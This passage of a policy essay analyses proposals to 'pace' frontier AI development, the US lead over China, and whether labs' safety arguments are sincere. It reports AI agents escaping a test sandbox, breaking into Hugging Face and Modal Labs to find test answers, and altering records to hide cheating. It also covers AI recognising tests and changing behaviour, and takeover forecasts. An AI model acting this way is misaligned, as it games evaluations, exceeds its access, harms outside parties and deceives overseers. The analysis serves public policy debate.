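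The worry about a thin lead has held up better. If the United States used a quarter of its lead for safety, as in Amodei's example, a three-month lead would give it about three weeks and a seven-month lead less than two months. Both leads are much shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hoped for in 2026.

But a lead of a few months can be useful if people know how to use it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within about five months of the model's announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*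 lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

This supports the view that open release erodes a lead, but not the view that the lead was worthless. Five months helps with finding software flaws because people already understand that task and can divide it among many teams. It would help much less with alignment if alignment requires an idea nobody has had.

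The measurements are only indirectly relevant to cooperation. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal once the United States had clearly won, and a lead of a few months is not a clear victory. The kind of agreement Katzke and Futerman favoured, between rivals who each doubt that they can win, fits the evidence better. The measurements don't show whether China would accept one, but Amodei believed in early 2025 that American officials who had tried to discuss AI safety with China had found little interest.

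## Pacing, or slowing down within the limits of the lead

In 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies adopted an idea close to Aschenbrenner's, that American developers should give up some speed while the United States is ahead and use the time for safety. They called this pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. Pacing does not require one careful company to be far ahead, as long as every American developer slows down equally.

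Definitions of pacing differ. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for Forethought, uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power companies use for it, while they continue to sell AI. In *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al. 2026), it means controlling when AI above a certain level of capability appears in a country. A pause stops improvement altogether. In November 2026 Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In December he said he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz 2026).

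### An escape and a letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the agents were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research model. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own test had caused it.

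More than 1,200 agents took part, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026). They divided up the work on a message board and altered records to hide their cheating, and some carried on even though they recognised it was wrong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, and that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

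The incident shows that many agents can cooperate on an attack nobody asked for, and that OpenAI's training had not reliably taught them which methods were off limits. It does not show AI seeking power for its own sake, because the agents were trying to get a better test score.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier AI on purpose, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind.

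The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted only the option of slowing down later with third-party support, not a pause. OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, likewise put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground.

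### Ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had recently published an international plan called *AI 2040: Plan A*. As 80,000 Hours summarises it, the United States and China would prohibit rapid takeoffs driven by automated research and make frontier training centres publish their methods. If the deal collapsed, each country could use kill switches to destroy computing power the other had built since the deal. The plan would let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no project could build an overwhelming lead.

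In *AI 2040*, the international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. After the letter, Lifland and colleagues suggested that it might be better to start domestically. They spent most of a week working out how and proposed four options.

1. The government temporarily stops companies from improving their frontier models, for example by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers. This is a pause, which they see as a stopgap.
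2. Companies must spend at least, say, 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. That leaves 5% for everything else, including private work on more capable models.
3. Companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
4. Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

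They would start with the simplest option and move to the harder ones, but would use either the second or the third, not both. The second relies on publication because an auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. If a company used its safety allowance to improve its models, it would have to publish the results, and its competitors could use them.

They consider the fourth option the best in principle, because a company could go faster whenever it could show that doing so was safe. But it depends on subjective estimates, and the example limit of 1% a month is not strict, since a company that stayed at that level for a year would run a total risk of about 11%.

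### What changed Amodei's mind

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though progress would "still seem fast". Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'* that Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

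Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Without limits, he said, AI could advance too fast for people to understand and control it.

The second was the Hugging Face incident. The damage was small, but he thought a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. He also refused to treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

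Amodei's first reason concerns takeoff, because he now expected less time than before. His second concerns alignment, because he had new evidence that current methods were not good enough. Pachocki had reached a similar conclusion about alignment. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, reports that Pachocki believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

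Amodei did not think he should have supported a slowdown earlier. He questioned what people who proposed one in 2023 would have done with the extra time, because models could not yet act coherently in the world, or deceive people and carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought the models of 2026 were dangerous enough to be worth studying, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

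This argument is strongest for research that depends on watching models misbehave, and weaker for other uses of time. Even without more capable models, companies could have spent 2023 improving their defences against theft, and governments could have started working out how to verify an agreement. By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 AI employees were complaining that tools of this kind did not exist.

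Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees so they could check its promises and report incidents, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

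### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Mowshowitz observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that disagreements about the need to pace often come from different expectations of how fast AI will improve. Amodei claimed that progress sped up, and the evidence from 2026 supports that claim better than it supports his explanation for it.

The testing organisation METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In August, Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* still cited a doubling time of seven months. On 20 November METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. It also reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested on coding and optimisation. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating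 AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one new model's unusually good results to more computing power and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

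These findings are more compatible than they seem. METR measures what models can do, not how much they add to research. AI can write nearly all of a company's code without making its research much faster if researchers still have to wait for experiments or for one another's decisions. Amodei's account may also fit Anthropic better than the whole industry. Noahpinion describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's models significantly outperformed people, given the same amount of time, at speeding up AI training.

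The choice of how to slow down depends on what is causing the acceleration. A rule against using the newest models for research would have a large effect if the cause is automated research, but a limit on computing power would do more if the cause is more chips. The cause also matters for Anthropic's own policy, because some of its promises to delay apply once automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. The company may be close to that point if automation explains the doubling that ABC News reported.

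### The limit set by China

Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei made his proposal on the condition that AI development in democracies slow by no more than American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Otherwise, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected the Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he thought China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

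Under this rule, the United States can slow down only by as much time as it leads China. Amodei thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but Anthropic had estimated the American lead that May as "at least several months", and most public measurements since then fall between three and seven months. On those figures, the United States cannot get an extra year by slowing down on its own. The rest has to come from a longer lead, from China slowing down too, or from some advantage that the figures leave out.

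If the United States slows down, China might slow down too, even without an agreement. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies have less to copy or steal if American models are less capable. *America First* makes the same argument for slowing down without a treaty. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and slows to half speed. If China's pace does not change, the lead lasts a year. If half of China's progress comes from American work and slows down with it, China moves at three-quarters of its original speed and the lead lasts two years.

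By November Amodei sounded less constrained by the rule. According to Mowshowitz, he argued that the United States had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to hold China back. He supported three bills aimed mainly at tightening controls on chips and the machines that make them.

### Computing power instead of months

Parrack argues that America's main advantage over China is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much, and that the few months by which its models are ahead are the wrong measure of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had made a similar argument in November 2025, recommending that the United States preserve its advantage in computing power and protect its secrets.

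The advantage is smaller for any one company. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable. On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, because researchers cannot split all their work into parallel experiments.

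An American laboratory could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's speed with about 29% of its own computing power. If it used 57% for research, twice as much computing power as its counterpart, it would move about 1.4 times as fast, so its lead would grow even while the other 43% went to safety and security.

The table applies this to a lead of six months, measured in Chinese progress. It assumes that China keeps working at its present pace.

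| American speed | How long the lead lasts if both sides are equally fast at full speed | How long it lasts if American research is 1.9 times as fast at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of full speed | 30 months | The lead grows |
| 50% | 12 months | 10 years |
| 25% | 8 months | 11 months |
| Complete pause | 6 months | 6 months |

If Parrack is right, the United States could develop AI at about half speed almost indefinitely, and could easily gain Amodei's extra year or two. But extra computing power doesn't help a country that has stopped using it to improve its models, so a complete pause can last only as long as the original lead. This is a better argument for pacing over pausing than the claim that a pause is politically infeasible.

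The ten-year figure depends heavily on the estimate that American research is 1.9 times as fast. If it is only 1.6 times as fast, half speed uses up the lead in two and a half years. Recent progress also gives some reason to doubt the estimate of 1.9. A company that moved 1.9 times as fast as its rival would gain nearly 11 months on it every year, but the gap between the best public American and Chinese models did not grow between early 2025 and late 2026. Chinese companies may be making up the difference by copying American work. American companies may be further ahead with models they haven't released, or may be finding each new step harder because they have to take it first. Extra computing power may also speed up research less than Parrack thinks.

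Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States did not. Four Chinese developers of equal size, working as one, would have slightly more computing power than the leading American laboratory. The United States would keep its national advantage, but no single American company could use all of it. This revives the case for merging the American companies, an idea Forethought tentatively rejected in 2024.

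Computing power also matters outside research. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States used the same amount for research, the United States would have about 17 times as much left as China for running AI in its economy and armed forces. Parrack thinks this would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. That is reassuring only if the two countries' systems are about equally good, because many weaker systems might not stop one that could find flaws they missed.

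Finally, Parrack doubts that working at full speed saves as much time as it seems to. By October, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned behaviour by its agents. A company that works more steadily may lose less time to accidents, in which case some pacing would not slow it down overall.

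### Theft, Chinese reactions and the meaning of a lead

A lead measured in months gives a developer little room to slow down if a rival can quickly erase it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could erase most of it overnight by distilling American models, stealing their weights or copying their algorithms. Parrack therefore wants companies to use some of the time they gain to improve security. Until they do, a slowdown that relies on the lead is risky. Theft would do less damage to the American advantage in computing power, because a stolen model still needs chips to run on.

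Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks what the United States is supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defences or more AI in its factories. The lead that matters is a concrete difference in what one side can do to the other, such as a cyberattack that the other can neither detect nor recover from. A country with a higher benchmark score still needs minerals, factories and trained engineers to build drones. A government therefore cannot follow the rule of slowing down by the size of its lead until it has decided how to measure that lead. The American lead is a few months on benchmarks and may be several years in computing power, but the United States may have no lead in manufacturing.

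Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will serve the Chinese state. Amodei partly addresses this in the passage Bauschard quotes, where the first danger he mentions is that the Chinese projects will fail at alignment. But if misalignment is the main danger, careless Chinese developers are a problem even when they are behind, because staying ahead of them does not by itself make their AI safe.

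China may see the rule as a way of keeping it behind. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that China had called pacing a "Cold War tactic". That response is understandable, because Amodei's plan combines talks with China and continued limits on the chips it can buy. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American projects before their advantage became permanent. In 2024, Katzke and Futerman had made much the same objection to a race. Pacing makes the danger less urgent because the American advantage grows more slowly, but the danger remains while the United States insists on staying ahead.

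If both countries slowed down, neither would be limited by the size of its lead. But each would find it hard to check on the other, according to a passage quoted in *Akash's Shortform*, apparently from Anthropic, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. The passage warns that whoever secretly carries on could "inherit the lead". It also says the company would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In September the White House took a much smaller step, setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

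### The accord and the 14-day wait

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei's essay, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, these include internal controls, internal and external audits, and supervision by company boards. In December, Reuters reported, the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027.

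Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that the accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of a law. Its commitments cover how companies check their work and set no limit on how fast they may go. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Outside auditors could still make pacing easier later, because a speed limit is of little use unless someone can check whether companies obey it.

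In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period between the end of a model's training and its first use in building more capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and that Amodei said the wait could get longer.

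Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days absurdly short. Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop. In this analogy, Amodei had seemed to offer to slow to 50 km/h in his September essay, but offered 85 in the new one. Even that, Häggström added, assumes that recursive self-improvement would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level.

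Over six generations, waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days to 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra time Amodei wanted. The real delay would be shorter, because a company can keep doing research with its previous model while it waits. If each new model doubles the speed of research, two weeks with the old model produce as much as one week with the new one, so the totals halve. In return for the delay, the new model can work on safety throughout the wait.

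The nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested would slow progress much more, but it would also use up the lead sooner if China did not slow down. On the same assumption about research speed, the wait Amodei proposed for the law would set American companies back 30 to 45 days per generation, so a six-month lead would last four to six generations. A nine-month wait would set them back four and a half months per generation and use up most of that lead in the first one.

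## Whether the arguments followed beliefs about risk or justified racing

Amodei's plan to slow down would make AI safer if he is right about takeoff and alignment. It would also keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones, with Anthropic near the front. Since AI companies began arguing for a careful leader, the people making the argument have often been in a position to become that leader. This raises the suspicion that they wanted to race and found the reasons afterwards.

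### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that people supported a single AI leader because of their beliefs about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. If so, their support should change when those beliefs change, even if they lose money, influence or a job as a result. The second is that they wanted themselves or their country to be first, and came up with the arguments later. In that case, they should keep the same conclusion as their premises change, and abandon promises once keeping them requires a large sacrifice.

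An event is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a sincere company would drop an expensive promise 60% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time. Seeing a company drop such a promise should then raise an undecided observer's estimate that it is insincere only from 50% to 60%. But if a sincere person would change sides at a personal sacrifice 30% of the time and an insincere one only 5%, seeing someone do so should raise the estimate that they are sincere from 50% to 86%.

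Sincere belief and self-interest can also coexist. People who think a careful company at the front makes the world safer are more likely to found one, and investors are more likely to fund them than people who want nobody to build AI. The most influential people will therefore favour building even if everyone means what they say. People also tend to check an argument less carefully when they like its conclusion. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts that superintelligence is coming at all, argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning care less about the damage they do along the way. If he is right, people who sincerely believe this may act more recklessly than those who only claim to.

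A speaker's motive does not settle whether an argument is sound. Whether chip controls lengthen the American lead, for example, does not depend on what Anthropic gains from them. But motives are directly relevant to the premise that a leader would use its lead for safety, because that is a prediction about the leader's own behaviour. They also matter when outsiders have to take a company's word for something, such as how quickly its unreleased models are improving.

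### Who believed what, and when

In the table, "none found" marks a belief that is missing from the speaker's main statements of that date.

| Who and when | View of speed | View of difficulty | Leader favoured | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2008 | Probably fast and local | Hard, but a small group might manage it | One careful research project | Donations, and perhaps being that project |
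| MIRI, 2017 | None found | Too hard for more than a limited task | One trustworthy project, well ahead | A role as its adviser |
| MIRI, 2024 | Sudden (Yudkowsky, 2021) | Extremely hard | None in AI; an alliance to halt it | Donations |
| OpenAI, 2015–16 | Gradual in public; possibly fast in private | None found in public | None in public; OpenAI in private | Recruiting researchers and catching up with Google |
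| OpenAI, 2018 | Uncertain, with broad effects before AGI | Broadly solvable within three years (Brockman, in private) | Any careful project close to AGI | Trust, while it feared DeepMind would win |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Slow at first, quick at the end | Easier if people learn from each release | Several projects that coordinate near the end | Sales of its newest models |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Gradual | Some problems may require a delay | None; wide access to AI | Sales of that access |
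| Anthropic, 2023 | Gradual at first | Unknown | A careful company near the front | Investment in frontier models |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Powerful AI perhaps one or two years away (Amodei, January) | None found | The United States, 12 to 24 months ahead | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Speeding up because AI helps build AI | Current methods are not good enough | American companies that slow down together but stay ahead of China | A planned share sale |
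| Christiano, 2018 | Probably slow | Solvable | None | A job at OpenAI |
| Christiano, November 2026 | One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | No current method has better than even odds | None; companies stop improving algorithms until they are secure | A seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | Gradual, but very fast by historical standards | Hard enough that a leader might fail | None | None obvious |
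| Kokotajlo, 2025–26 | About a year from superhuman programmer to superintelligence | Hard enough that a race could end in AI takeover | Several companies under a US-China deal | Attention for his forecasting group |
| US government under Biden | Soon and fast, in influential policy circles | None found | The United States, by denying China chips | National power |
| US government, 2025 | AGI not close, according to some officials | None found | The United States, by exporting its technology | National power and support from technology investors |

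OpenAI and Anthropic changed their views on takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and the right kind of leader, but each new view allowed them to keep building frontier models. The hypothesis that their arguments justified racing predicts this pattern. But the pattern also reflects a selection effect, because a company that decided to stop would no longer be a leading AI company.

### The race with China

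American policy toward China is the clearest case of support for racing that continued after officials dropped the beliefs behind it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, describes three ideas that became popular in Washington under President Biden: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate permanently. If all three are true, it makes sense to keep chips from China. Under President Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The government still wanted to win, but David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, redefined winning as having the world run on American technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

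The policy behind the slogan did change with the beliefs, though. If the race has no sudden finish line, the United States has more reason to sell chips to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* interprets such sales as a sign that Washington has not been racing consistently. The change is weak evidence about anyone's sincerity, because the officials under Trump were different people with ties to different companies.

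Much earlier, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the story of a race was dangerous in itself, in addition to any actual race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and a greater risk of conflict. But they thought the story had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

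By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had become much more critical, concluding that the race story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. It says that many of the story's promoters benefit from it, and that the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them American.

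Some evidence suggests that China was not racing to build superintelligence. According to Transformer, China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that want to build AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But China can compete hard in AI without aiming for superintelligence, and some Americans who misjudged its aims may have done so honestly.

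How people used the race story reveals more about their motives. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Private emails from those years show that OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind most. In its 2025 comments on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

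Other companies and their allies cited China to argue against safety rules. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to test powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up rules that might slow their own developers to outrun an adversary. An article in Lawfare describes similar advertisements supporting a proposal to block state AI laws, but argues that AI competition has no finish line and that its discoveries leak quickly.

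This reverses the safety case for a lead. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead over China so that American developers would have time for careful work, while the opponents of SB 1047 wanted developers to skip required tests so that the country could keep its lead. Someone who thinks alignment is easy or the danger remote can sincerely hold the second view, but it can't be a way of gaining time for safety if developers never use that time for safety work.

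Personal gain is harder to interpret. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. These investments are consistent with sincere belief in the forecast as well as with a cynical attempt to promote a fund.

Describing AI development as a race can also turn it into one. When the American AI plan appeared in 2025, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that its opening line about a race for "global dominance" made it hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

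### Missions and promises

American non-profits describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

- In 2016 OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", without needing to make money, and to share its plans openly.
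- In 2018 it removed the promise of openness.
- In 2021 it made developing safe AI its own goal, instead of helping the world to do so.
- In 2022 it added that its AI would "safely" benefit humanity.
- In 2024 it cut the text to a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The references to safety and to freedom from financial pressure were gone.

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that every earlier filing had contained the word "safely", but Willison's comparison shows that the word appeared only in 2022. The earlier versions did refer to safe AI.

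The 2018 cut fits Sutskever's belief, expressed privately two years earlier, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The 2024 cut fits the racing hypothesis better. Gioino reports that OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company. OpenAI said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal", an explanation that doesn't involve a new view of the danger. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profits at Tufts University, concluded that the company was putting profits above safety and that its boards would now be harder to hold to account. But OpenAI still mentioned safety when describing its mission online, so the filing is weak evidence of what its leaders believed.

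OpenAI and Anthropic also weakened specific promises as keeping them became more likely to require a sacrifice. OpenAI, by then one of the leaders, left the stop-and-assist promise out of its 2026 principles. In February 2026, Anthropic made its promises about pausing depend partly on its competitors.

Anthropic had not decided that AI was safe. It reasonably argued that pausing while others continued would help careless rivals, but it could have foreseen this in 2023. Either it had thought too little about competition, or it found the promise to pause easier to make when it did not expect to have to keep it soon.

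### Changes of mind that had a cost

MIRI's shift to supporting a worldwide halt is strong evidence that beliefs about risk can drive support for a single leader. MIRI had hoped to build the first Friendly AI or advise whoever did, but it abandoned that plan as it came to think alignment was harder. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes its argument (Aaronson 2026). Alarm can attract donations and readers, but it had done so for the Friendly AI project too, so that incentive does not explain why MIRI changed its conclusion.

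Kokotajlo publicly retracted an important part of his own argument about small leads. He also resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that it was not behaving responsibly (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). The next year he helped write *AI 2027*, warning against the race that OpenAI was in. In one of its two endings, a slowdown leads to beneficial AI, and in the other, a race ends with AI in control (Perry World House, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*).

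In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of AI training research there and at OpenAI. Smith quotes him accusing both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon denied that talk of extinction was a marketing stunt and said that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. If they were exaggerating the danger to sell AI, one would expect them to sound more alarmed in the press. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

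These statements show that people inside the companies sincerely fear AI, but not that they sincerely believe a careful leader would reduce the danger. Someone can fear AI and still find it convenient to conclude that their own company should build it.

Paul Christiano had long expected a relatively gradual takeoff and thought that people would make AI safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But on 9 November 2026 he began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that even the American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought the chance of this within three years was "something like a coin flip" if AI development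 continued as fast as possible.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a week later, Christiano put the risk of takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Without a slowdown, he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He also thought that no single current approach had a better than even chance of letting people control it. One difficulty he described in Toronto is that AI systems can recognise a test and change their behaviour (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

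Christiano had worried about AI takeover for years, and had given a talk on it in 2023, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, but his view of how soon to expect it changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to evidence from METR.

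Christiano also changed his advice, and now wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they were secure against theft. He expected securing themselves to take them at least months and perhaps a year. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could use stolen work to overtake it. He still considered a lead useful, but thought companies had to secure it before relying on it.

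His proposal would hurt OpenAI by stopping some of its central research, even though he sits on the board and safety committee of the foundation that oversees the company. He said that he was speaking as a private citizen and that few people shared his view. Alarming forecasts make a safety expert more important, but loyalty to OpenAI would not easily explain his proposal.

Companies' sacrifices have been smaller or harder to interpret. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022, and its six-week delay in November 2026 did it no obvious harm. It suffered a larger interruption in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from the rest, so it had to disable the models for all customers. It must have lost revenue, but the government imposed that loss, so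 it does not show what a company would give up by choice.

### The call to slow down

Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown is the hardest case to classify because both hypotheses predict much of it. In January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable, and the developments that changed his mind directly concerned the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment, as the belief hypothesis predicts. But he made the call when Anthropic was doing well and preparing to go public, and he wanted competitors to slow down too while the United States stayed ahead of China.

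Two days later, the Chinese commentary *阿莫迪的响指* (锦缎, 2026) argued that the timing helped Anthropic present slower growth as a choice. It said Anthropic was offering investors discipline, other AI companies a reason to spend less, and business customers a supplier they could trust. But it also called Amodei's reasons for slowing down sound. It suggested that there might really be a cliff ahead and that the front-runner might also want to make its lead permanent.

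Dave Karpf, a regular critic of technology executives' manifestos, likewise accepted that Amodei was sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that all of Amodei's proposals benefited Anthropic and that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did better by that test. According to 锦缎, Altman said it would not list its shares in 2026 because the timing was wrong during a dispute about AI safety. But Karpf trusted Altman less than Amodei. A company may also delay a share sale because it expects a poor price, so the timing of a listing is an uncertain guide to how worried an executive is.

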